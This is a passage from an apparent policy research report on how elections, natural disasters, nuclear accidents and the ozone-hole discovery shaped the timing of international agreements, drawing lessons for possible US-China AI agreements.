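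In OECD countries, a mostly rich group, ratification of environmental treaties was 31 percent more likely than usual in months seven to twelve after an election. It did not rise in the first six months, which Cazals and Sauquet attribute to the time a government needs to organise itself. In developing countries, ratification was 36 percent more likely in the six months before an election. These treaties often require less of poorer countries, and joining can bring finance, technology or goodwill from donors, so a leader may want to ratify before the vote.

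The evidence that rich countries delay ratifying treaties until after elections is weaker than it first appears. They ratified more after elections, but ratification did not fall beforehand, as it should have if governments were holding treaties back. In both halves of the pre-election year it was slightly above its usual rate, although the difference was within the margin of error.

Cazals and Sauquet also found that in the OECD countries, ratification in a government's first six months was about 60 percent lower when a different party had taken over than when the governing party had stayed in office.

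Werth's master's thesis, *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation* (2020), repeated the analysis for 36 OECD countries with data up to 2017. It found the same pattern, but much weaker. Ratification was about 6 percent below its usual rate in roughly the first seven months after an election and about 6 percent above it in the next seven, but neither difference was clearly different from zero. New governments that were greener than their predecessors ratified soon after the election, while other new governments were slower. This gives some support to the rival explanation, because the timing of ratification depended partly on what the winners wanted.

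Werth also looked at when governments sign treaties. Signatures of multilateral treaties had little connection with election dates, presumably because countries sign together at a conference whose date no single government controls. Governments signed fewer bilateral treaties as an election approached and more afterwards. These are simple counts and cover far fewer bilateral treaties than multilateral ones, but they suggest that elections may affect the timing of a deal between two governments, such as the United States and China, more than that of a large conference.

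### Elections as a bargaining advantage

An election can also help a government get better terms. Schneider (2013), in *Domestic Elections and Distributional Bargaining in the European Union*, examined the EU's annual budget negotiations from 1977 to 2006 and found that, under some conditions, governments obtained more from the budget before an election. She argues that the other governments help a colleague look competent to voters because they expect the same favour when their own elections come. This exchange depends on elections falling at different times, since not everyone can get an unusually large share of the same budget.

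Kleine and Minaudier describe a similar finding about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty and attaches conditions to its loans. Rickard and Caraway (2014) found that loans negotiated with democracies shortly before an election were less likely to include strict conditions on labour policy than loans negotiated when elections were further away. This fits Putnam's argument that constraints at home can strengthen a negotiator.

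Rickard and Caraway found no sign that governments timed their loans to take advantage of this. Stone (2008), however, found that governments facing elections preferred to wait until after the vote to turn to the IMF. If so, the governments that borrow just before an election may be the ones that cannot wait, which makes them harder to compare with other borrowers.

Both findings show that the terms of agreements change before elections, but neither shows that agreements become more likely. In an agreement on AI, the concession might be weaker inspection or looser limits, which would make the deal easier to sign but less valuable.

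### Shared deadlines and crises

Negotiations may move faster when all the parties face the same election. *Time is of the essence*, an analysis of 599 controversial EU laws proposed and adopted between 1999 and 2009, found that decisions came faster on proposals negotiated before European Parliament elections. All member states hold these elections within a few days of one another every five years. The Parliament had to approve all 599 laws, so both sides had the same deadline.

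Kleine and Minaudier's data end in the 2000s, and newer work has not updated their estimates for elections. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, studied 2,139 EU laws that were pending or adopted between 1999 and 2024, but did not include national elections as a variable. They found that, with other factors held constant, laws the Commission proposed in response to a shared crisis, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, were some 70 to 80 percent more likely to pass in any given month.

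Proposals that national leaders had singled out at a summit also passed faster, but the leaders' mention no longer helped once a proposal had been pending for about two and a half years. Crisis laws differ from ordinary ones in more than the attention they get, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of attention. Still, a shared crisis seems to speed up lawmaking at least as much as a close national election slows it.

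### From EU laws to AI agreements

The EU is a permanent forum in which most proposals eventually pass. In Bressanelli and colleagues' data, governments and the Parliament adopted 2,201 laws, while 260 proposals failed or were withdrawn. A lower hazard of adoption therefore usually delays a law rather than preventing it. AI negotiations have no guaranteed place on anyone's agenda, so governments may not return to a text they put aside for an election, especially if the next government dislikes it.

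Kleine warns against applying the results crudely outside the EU. EU law binds governments strongly, so they have little reason to fear that a partner's next government will back out. Under a looser agreement, they would have more reason to wait until after the partner's election. Kleine and Minaudier add that most of the EU's negotiating is done by officials, who do not leave to campaign, whereas talks between leaders compete with the campaign for the leaders' time. For both reasons, elections might disrupt AI summits more than EU law-making. But Kleine and Minaudier also expect governments to be more willing to sign before a close election if they can keep their positions secret, and two rival powers may find secrecy easier than 27 EU members do.

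The EU slowdown is therefore better evidence about electoral calendars than about scarce attention. Kleine and Minaudier doubt that distraction explains it, but they say more research is needed to separate the possible causes.

The treaty studies are also limited because they measure ratification, which comes after negotiation. Governments can ratify one after another, so staggered elections may only delay a treaty's entry into force. Ratification rates offer little evidence about whether governments could settle the text of an AI agreement that nobody has drafted. Cazals and Sauquet suggest that organisers could time conferences to suit the electoral calendars of key countries. They concede that no date is likely to suit every leader, and think scheduling would be easier for regional or bilateral agreements.

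None of these estimates covers China. It is not an EU member, and Cazals and Sauquet included only countries with competitive elections. China's Communist Party holds a congress every five years, but these studies cannot show whether that political timetable slows agreements. At most, they describe the American side of a negotiation between the United States and China.

Even on the American side, elections affect only part of the calendar. The 60 days before a presidential election are about 4 percent of a four-year term. Adding the six months afterwards, when a new governing party tends to be slow to ratify treaties, brings the total to eight months, or a sixth of the term. If talks on AI also stall during the other five-sixths, the electoral calendar is probably not the main reason. Attention may lapse then for other reasons, which studies of elections do not measure.

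### Kleine's two remedies

Kleine doubts that governments could reduce the disruption by leaving negotiations to officials or by holding them informally, away from public scrutiny, because elected ministers must still approve the result and have an incentive to delay anything unpopular. The EU data support her doubts, since officials already do most of the negotiating there and the slowdown occurs anyway. Officials might still be useful in AI talks if they could finish a draft during a campaign, ready for ministers' return.

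She also suggests that the large democracies in an organisation could coordinate their election dates, so that the disruption comes all at once, though she notes that constitutions would be an obstacle. Early elections would be another, since 68 of the 139 elections studied by Kleine and Minaudier came before the end of the normal term. Coordinated dates would also distract the negotiating parties at the same time, as may have happened with AI policy in 2024, when the EU, Britain and the United States all voted within five months.

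It would be simpler to schedule negotiations around elections, as Kleine also recommends. This is hardly possible for a group as large as the EU, where the 60-day periods before the 139 elections would have covered about two-thirds of the time from 1976 to 2009 if none had overlapped. It would be much easier for two governments, and talks between the United States and China would have to avoid only one national electoral calendar.

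## Natural disasters: large studies of attention and policy change

Outside election periods, officials' attention depends largely on events, which compete for news coverage. Natural disasters are the best-studied of these events. Researchers have dates and death tolls for thousands of them, and governments do not choose when earthquakes happen. Disasters can therefore be used to test whether attention causes governments to act and whether dramatic events open policy windows. The timing hypothesis depends on both claims, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

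### Two storms in India

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm of similar size had struck India. The networks reported it, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received American relief.

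*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency on the scene, sent relief in 19 percent of cases.

Comparing disasters that made the news with disasters that did not would be misleading, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, and officials who already plan to help may alert reporters. The Olympic Games come close to an experiment that keeps some disasters off the air at random. Organisers set the dates years ahead, and the Games do not affect how severe a disaster is. During the Games, the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day, and most of their evening bulletins last only half an hour, which leaves less time for disasters. If disasters during the Games get less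 relief than similar disasters at other times, lost coverage is the most likely reason.

Eisensee and Strömberg also measured news pressure, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gives to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. The daily figure reached sixteen and a half minutes on 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder. They adjusted for country, type of disaster and year, and also for month, because storms and slow news are both seasonal.

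A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to reach the news and about 6 percentage points less likely to receive relief, a drop of nearly a third from the usual relief rate. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of relief by 3 percentage points. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day, and a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many as one at the quietest.

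These estimates are rough. Only 448 of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympics to count, and the published standard error implies that the loss of relief could be between 1 and 11 points. When Eisensee and Strömberg kept only the disasters with complete casualty figures, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The Games might also distract officials directly, rather than through the news. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and the effect on relief stayed the same. They also left out the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, and the estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed among the rest. A national crisis may well keep officials too busy to respond to a disaster abroad, but a slow news period by itself is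 unlikely to make them send more aid.

Coverage affects relief more for some disasters than for others. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 was certain to bring American relief regardless of coverage, and many small floods had no chance of it. Averaged over all disasters, coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which get on the air only if little else is happening, the estimate is nearly 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

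This is good evidence that attention changes what governments do, but the decision studied was small. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000, and an office already existed to handle the rest. Nobody had to draft a text or persuade another government. Joint action needs more attention for longer, so competing news might hinder it more, though we cannot estimate how much more from the relief data.

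Competing news also does not necessarily make attention asynchronous. The Simpson trial mainly distracted Americans, but the Olympics occupy many countries in the same fortnight, so they reduce the attention available for joint action without causing governments to focus on an issue at different times. Some news also increases coverage of disasters. The networks were about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported another of the same type on a different continent in the previous three days.

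### Attention in several countries at once

Coverage depends heavily on the type of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. The networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and eruptions but fewer than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. These figures come from American broadcasts before 2003, and coverage in other countries might have followed a different pattern.

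Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, found that the types of disaster that draw foreign coverage are much the same in most reporting countries. They used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure how much more foreign media wrote about a country in the three days after a disaster there. Across 3,769 disasters since 2016, coverage rose by 7.4 percent after earthquakes, 2.9 percent after technological accidents such as transport crashes, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. They found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

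But the amount of coverage depended on where the victims lived. Fetzer and Garg used a model fitted to their data to predict coverage of hypothetical storms. German media would give a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Indian media would give a storm that killed 45 people in Bangladesh as much extra coverage as one that killed 100 in Italy or Mexico. The same event can therefore be a major story in one country and a minor one in another, even when both report it in the same week.

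Social ties and genetic similarity between two populations strengthened the effect of the death toll on coverage. Trade links mattered much less, so heavy trade between the United States and China would not by itself lead their media to notice each other's accidents. The model accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation in coverage, and much of what makes a foreign disaster newsworthy remains unknown.

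Scheduled international events may do more to align attention. Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, studied 1.2 million articles from 2,481 online outlets in 22 European countries between 2014 and 2019. Unusual heat led to more news about climate change, especially when it coincided with something else that drew attention to the subject, such as a UN climate summit. More climate news in national outlets raised public concern, but attention soon faded.

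Peisker and colleagues also cite research on Australian, German and Indian newspapers, in which the summits affected climate coverage more than extreme weather did. Unlike a heatwave, which affects only some countries, a summit takes place on the same date for all of them.

### What voters reward

Attention after a disaster can go towards helping the victims or preventing the next disaster, and politicians have reason to prefer whichever wins votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the two using data on federal spending and presidential election results in more than 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004. The study followed each county over time so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results.

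Where the government raised disaster relief from $1 to $10 per resident over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on collective purposes such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that a government started and finished within one term. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

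Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness in three steps.

1. One percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved $49.4 million.
2. One percent of preparedness spending over two cycles came to $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by this cost gives $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle.
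3. A levee goes on working after that, so they added the savings from later cycles. They discounted these by 4 percent a year for interest and 6 percent for wear, which gave a total of about $15 per dollar.

This estimate is also very uncertain. The standard error implies that the saving in one cycle could be as little as $1.60 or as much as $13. These figures are also averages, and the next dollar would save less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. But even at the low figure, preparedness paid for itself within one cycle, though it won the president no extra votes.

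Other researchers doubt that voters are so indifferent. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings may be right, because people can support a programme without voting for the president who paid for it. However, the JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* describes an analysis of surveys of more than 600,000 people, which found that after the German floods of 2021 voters preferred disaster relief to action on climate change.

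An exceptional disaster can win votes for prevention, at least for a while. In January 2005 experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support was 67 percent in Los Angeles County, although most of the work would not directly affect it. Katrina had opened a policy window in another jurisdiction, where experts had already identified the problem.

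In New Orleans itself, concern about flooding soon gave way to other worries. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named hurricane protection as the top concern. The later question asked for one answer instead of two, which exaggerates the fall but probably does not account for all of it. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to strengthen the city's defences, with completion due in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

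### Do disasters change policy?

California's vote might be a rare case, remembered because it was dramatic. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for a general pattern in 85 countries. They used data from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN programme that began in 2005, in which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks such as early warning and emergency planning. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as the difference between a country's average scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015.

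They then compared this change with the number of hazard events in each country in 2007–2011 and with the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured each figure against the country's own average over the previous 10 to 40 years, because a flood that would shock one country is routine in another. The full dataset contained 10,976 events going back to 1970.

Countries that had suffered more than usual improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. This held across income levels, types of hazard and comparison periods, with few exceptions. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times their long-term average, partly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, yet its scores did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times their average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

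This result counts against the simple idea that more disasters lead to more reform. It counts less against Birkland's theory of focusing events, because he expected such events to be rare. The database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, so several moderate floods can make a period look bad even if the public remembers none of them. Nohrstedt and colleagues describe natural hazards as potential focusing events, whose influence depends on politics.

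That defence would make the theory impossible to refute if a disaster counted as a focusing event only once it had changed policy. A fair test would select sudden, rare and concentrated disasters before looking at what followed, and would measure attention separately from policy. The 85-country study does not measure attention, so it cannot distinguish disasters that governments ignored from those they debated for months without changing policy.

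The scores may also understate reform, because a disaster might show officials that their warning system was worse than they had thought, and an honest official would then lower the score just as reform was beginning. The study might miss a modest effect too. The scores varied so much that two equally sized groups of countries would have to differ by about 0.2 points, roughly the average improvement, before anyone could rule out chance. But most of the estimates run against the idea that disasters bring reform, so a large positive effect is unlikely.

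Comparing harder-hit countries with others also misses any lesson that all of them learned together. Nearly three-quarters of the countries reported progress, regardless of how hard they had been hit. Nohrstedt and colleagues mention two regional cases that their national data could not capture: the EU's flood-prevention policy after the 2002 floods and the Indian Ocean warning system after the 2004 tsunami. Both disasters struck several countries at once and led to joint action.

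Natural disasters seem to shift the attention of political parties less than that of newspapers. *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention* (Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues, 2024) analysed press releases with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after an event with the change over the same period where no event occurred. According to the LSE, the data covered 260,000 releases from 68 parties in nine European countries between 2010 and 2020, and the events were fatal storms, floods, wildfires and spells of extreme temperature. Only Green parties paid more attention to the environment afterwards.

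The Green exception supports the rival explanation, since it suggests that parties use an event when it suits what they already want. But the measure could miss some attention to floods, because a party could promise money to flooded towns without mentioning the environment. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that this kind of promise is what voters would reward.

The type of disaster also affects whether anyone uses the attention to argue for prevention. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the American politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, summarise what witnesses told Congress. When a hearing concerned a specific earthquake or hurricane, they talked mostly about relief. At other hearings, witnesses on earthquakes talked mostly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme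 to limit future damage, while witnesses on hurricanes still talked about relief.

Birkland's explanation is that earthquakes involve more "politics". His model predicts attention from media coverage, damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of voices in the debate and their attitudes. It also fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. One likely reason is that the earthquake programme gave specialists something to defend and improve between disasters. In Kingdon's terms, they had a solution ready when a policy window opened.

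### From disasters to AI incidents

An AI incident would compete with other news for attention. Most AI incidents so far have been closer to Eisensee and Strömberg's borderline disasters than to the 2004 tsunami, and coverage made the most difference in borderline cases. If a serious AI failure became public during a war or a corruption scandal in one country, that country's government might not respond officially, while governments elsewhere took it up.

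The attention an AI incident gets would also depend on its type. Foreign coverage of disasters rises substantially only above about 20 deaths, and it favours sudden events. A crash caused by faulty software might be covered like a transport accident. A stolen model or a narrowly avoided attack causes no deaths and perhaps leaves nothing to film, so it might get as little attention as a drought. The comparison is loose, because people fear new technologies in ways that they do not fear natural hazards.

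The voter behavior that Healy and Malhotra found may be the more serious problem for joint action. Testing AI systems before release is a form of preparedness, and when it works, no incident occurs. Much of the benefit of preventing a cross-border harm also goes to foreigners, who have no vote. After an incident that alarmed several countries, each government would have a reason to compensate its own victims, open its own inquiry and perhaps ban the product before working on a common agreement. Their policy windows could then coincide but produce only separate national measures.

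Voters may reward prevention when they can see it. Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the September 2001 attacks as an example, and add that the incentive may have led to excessive security. An AI agreement with visible inspections might therefore be easier to defend at home than one that relied on confidential tests, regardless of which was better.

Natural disasters are also an unusually easy case for policy change in one respect, because no industry depends on earthquakes for its income. Oil spills are closer to AI, since a company causes the harm and would have to pay for stricter rules. After an AI incident, the companies involved would have strong reasons to dispute what happened and resist new limits. Most of the disaster studies involve no comparable opposition.

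## Nuclear accidents and the ozone hole: when shocks led to treaties

Nuclear accidents and ozone depletion, like oil spills, involve industries with something to lose from stricter rules. People who ask whether a disaster could lead to an agreement on AI often cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and Fukushima in Japan, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. All four events drew attention in many countries, but only two led to new binding treaties within a few years.

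| Shock | Harm outside the country | Already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None | A nuclear agency with voluntary safety codes | Voluntary guidelines, 1984 and 1985 |
| Ozone hole, published May 1985 | Possible everywhere | A framework convention and a mandate for further talks | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | The same agency, with guidelines on warning neighbours | Two binding conventions, September 1986 |
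| Fukushima, March 2011 | Very little | The same agency, with three binding safety conventions | Non-binding action plan, September 2011 |

Simultaneous attention could explain the two successes, but so could existing institutions, a clear cause or interests that happened to coincide.

### Three Mile Island: attention without a treaty

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island overheated and its core partly melted. Almost no radiation escaped and nobody was injured, but around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened twelve days earlier. A comparison of historical "warning shots" in The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI and geopolitics, describes the reaction abroad. France and the Netherlands sent observers, anti-nuclear groups demonstrated in West Germany, and the accident sharpened an existing dispute over nuclear power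 in Sweden. (A warning shot, in this sense, is an event that makes a more extreme future danger seem real.)

Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on civilian nuclear power, also had a proposal ready. According to Fischer's history of the agency, he recommended two international conventions, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents promptly and the other on helping each other afterwards. The agency's Board of Governors, which represents member governments, rejected both because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. It welcomed a larger safety programme, provided that voluntary contributions paid for the expansion in 1979. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety.

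After Three Mile Island, then, governments paid attention at the same time and had an institution and a proposal, but they still declined a treaty. This favours the rival explanation, that governments' interests determine whether they agree to one. Because no radiation had crossed a border, few governments could see what they would gain from a binding duty.

In the United States, regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. The international response was slower. Experts met in 1982 to discuss how countries should help each other in an emergency, and the IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notification of accidents a year later, almost six years after the accident. These guidelines had little effect until Chernobyl.

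### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and the first alarm abroad came two days later, when workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected unusual radiation. On 21 May the IAEA's Board called for drafts of two conventions, on the subjects Eklund had proposed seven years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries started work on 21 July and agreed both texts by consensus on 15 August. The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a "speed record" for agreements between governments.

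The drafters were quick partly because they could build on existing guidelines, which the Board had asked them to take into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). The treaty texts and the guidelines are very similar. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended that countries report any release of radioactive material that might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses the same phrase to define its scope. Under both documents, countries are to provide the location and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast where it will go, and the results of monitoring. Soviet and American experts had both taken part in the 1984 meeting that wrote the guidelines. Three Mile Island thus contributed to the treaties, because the negotiators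 of 1986 took most of their text from the slow technical work that followed it.

The conventions also imposed few obligations on the governments that signed them. The notification convention requires a country to warn others of an accident that could harm them, but it does not regulate how anyone builds or runs a reactor. Its list of covered activities leaves out nuclear weapons, and countries may choose whether to report accidents outside that list. A country can opt out of both binding arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The convention needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force, which it did on 27 October 1986. By August 1987 the signatories included the United States, the Soviet Union and China, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

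Binding rules on reactor safety took much longer. IAEA officials had wanted a convention since the 1960s, but serious work began only after the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed one at a conference in September 1991. The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994 and took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Even then, the drafters declined to make the IAEA's technical codes compulsory. The IAEA's Board had made the same choice in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, and confirmed it in the 1980s. Governments thus refused binding technical standards both when nuclear safety was a minor issue and when it was a major one, so the refusals are hard to explain by political attention.

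National policies also diverged after 1986. Italy shut and dismantled its four nuclear plants, while France's programme hardly changed. Governments set such different limits on radioactivity in food that, according to Fischer's history, strawberries considered safe in one country could be rejected in another. Although the same cloud had alarmed these countries in the same weeks, and they agreed within months on a duty to warn each other, they took three years, until 1989, to agree on an international standard for food in trade.

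Demand for the IAEA's safety reviews gives a rough measure of how long the concern lasted. The agency sends experts to inspect the operation of a power plant if the country's government asks. It sent one such mission in 1983, two in 1984 and four in 1985. The number rose to 11 in 1989, then settled at five to seven a year until 1995. Like the American agencies that Peters and Hogwood studied, the programme shrank after its peak but remained busier than it had been before.

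Several conditions had changed since 1979, so the conventions cannot be attributed to any one of them. The IAEA was necessary, or nearly so. The Option Space argues that without it the Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by the West, and the West might have refused to attend one called by Moscow. But the IAEA had existed in 1979 too. The new conditions were that fallout had landed on countries that had no say over the reactor, a text was available, and the Soviet leadership had become more willing to discuss its failures. Countries with nuclear industries also needed to reassure the public. At the special session that adopted the conventions, one delegate said that "the future of the nuclear industry" was at stake, according to the IAEA's record. Fallout drew governments' attention to the same problem and gave them a shared interest in it at the same time, so the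 Chernobyl case cannot show which mattered more.

### Fukushima and an election in Baden-Württemberg

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The accident has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. Governments around the world reviewed their nuclear policies within days but reached different conclusions.

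In Germany the accident coincided with an election campaign. Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy south-western state that Chancellor Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) had governed since 1953, was due to vote on 27 March. The previous autumn her government had extended the operating lives of Germany's nuclear plants. On 15 March, four days after the tsunami, she announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power and the immediate closure of the oldest plants, as World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* reported.

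The CDU and its liberal partner, the Free Democrats, together won 44.3 percent of the vote, against 24.2 percent for the Greens and 23.1 percent for the Social Democrats, according to The Local. The Greens, who had always opposed nuclear power, were about to lead a state government for the first time. They also gained strongly in Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted the same day. Stützle (2011) wrote in *Balance of power* that some people in Baden-Württemberg who had already voted by post asked in vain to change their ballots.

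Nuclear power was the most important issue of the campaign, according to the article *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, but not the only reason for the result. The CDU's candidate was extremely unpopular, many voters wanted a change of government anyway, and the Free Democrats lost heavily. The Local also reports anger over Libya and the euro. Still, the two sides were only three points apart, so the outcome would have been a tie if 1.5 percent of voters had switched sides, and such a prominent issue could easily have moved that many.

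The campaign probably influenced the moratorium, since Merkel had an obvious reason to act before polling day. It is less clear that the campaign explains what came next. The moratorium was due to end in June, and the next federal election was not until 2013, so she could have reopened the plants with two years to spare. Instead, parliament voted that summer to close every plant by the end of 2022. (The last three shut in April 2023.)

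The state election may have contributed by changing who could block legislation. OSW, a Polish research institute, calculated that Merkel's coalition would hold only 25 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, and suggested that this might affect nuclear policy. In Putnam's terms, the election shrank the set of nuclear policies the government could get accepted at home. But German opposition to nuclear power began long before the campaign. The AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011) traces the Greens' success to the "deep scars" Chernobyl had left in Germany.

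Britain and China faced no comparable election. Britain's next general election was four years away, and its government ordered a safety review but kept its plans for new reactors. China, where voters do not choose the government, suspended approvals of new plants on 16 March, the day after Merkel's announcement, and resumed them in October 2012. The Chinese government reacted about as fast as the German one, so a quick response did not require an election. Elections may help to explain why Germany's pause became permanent and China's did not, as may China's desire for far more electricity and its lack of a Green party.

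After the Fukushima accident, IAEA members adopted a non-binding action plan in September 2011. The Option Space contrasts this with Chernobyl, where fallout reached many countries, the IAEA could draft treaties quickly and political conditions were favourable. There was also less left to agree on after Fukushima, because governments already had conventions on notification, assistance and reactor safety. The obvious next step was the kind of binding technical requirement they had refused since 1974.

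Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design new plants, and where possible upgrade old ones, to prevent large releases of radiation. A conference in February 2015 could not reach consensus on it and issued a non-binding declaration instead. The earlier refusals suggest that the amendment would have had trouble even in 2011, though a supporter of the timing hypothesis could argue that it came too late, because attention to Fukushima had faded by 2015.

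### The ozone hole: a treaty process that came before the shock

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In March 1985, 28 countries nevertheless adopted the Vienna Convention, agreeing to share information and cooperate on monitoring. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes, an accompanying resolution allowed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiating a protocol to regulate CFCs.

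Two months later, *Nature* published the discovery of the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls the news "a worldwide sensation", and there were rumours of blind sheep. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, and dozens of countries met in Montreal the following September to sign the protocol.

This sequence fits Kingdon's account unusually well, since diplomats had prepared a process and the discovery gave them a reason to hurry. Little can be attributed to the shock alone, because governments had decided to allow negotiations before anyone outside a small group of scientists had heard of the hole. The discovery may have produced stronger limits, or the same limits sooner, but nobody can know what the talks would have achieved without it.

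The cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain during most of the negotiations. David Fahey, an American atmospheric scientist, told E&E News in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* that several theories competed until 1987, when he and colleagues flew a NASA research aircraft into the hole. Their measurements provided the "smoking gun" that chlorine was responsible. Governments had negotiated for months based on the 1974 theory and the general evidence against CFCs, so a treaty does not strictly require a clear cause.

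Interests had shifted considerably by then, especially in the United States. Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but records published in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) show that his Council of Economic Advisers helped sway the cabinet and that he sent the negotiators handwritten guidance. The Option Space attributes much of the change to DuPont, a leading CFC producer, which it says had developed profitable alternatives and so came to support controls. Falkner (2005) also treats business support for regulation as a key ingredient of the ozone treaty. If DuPont's change of position removed the main obstacle, better-timed political attention could not have replaced it.

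The negotiators also limited what they asked for at first. A former American negotiator told the oral history project ADST that the initial talks covered eight chemicals. The protocol allowed governments to tighten the controls later, and they did so repeatedly from 1990. According to The Option Space, the world has since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. A modest first agreement does not guarantee stricter rules later, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety had no similar success in adding them.

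Holding elections at different times did little visible damage to the Montreal Protocol talks. West Germany, Britain and Italy all held national elections between January and June 1987, during the nine months of formal talks. If Kleine and Minaudier's estimates for EU laws apply here, each campaign might have delayed the talks by a few weeks, but countries still signed the protocol in September. The talks had a schedule and a UN agency to run them, and officials could keep working while ministers campaigned.

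### The financial crisis of 2007–08

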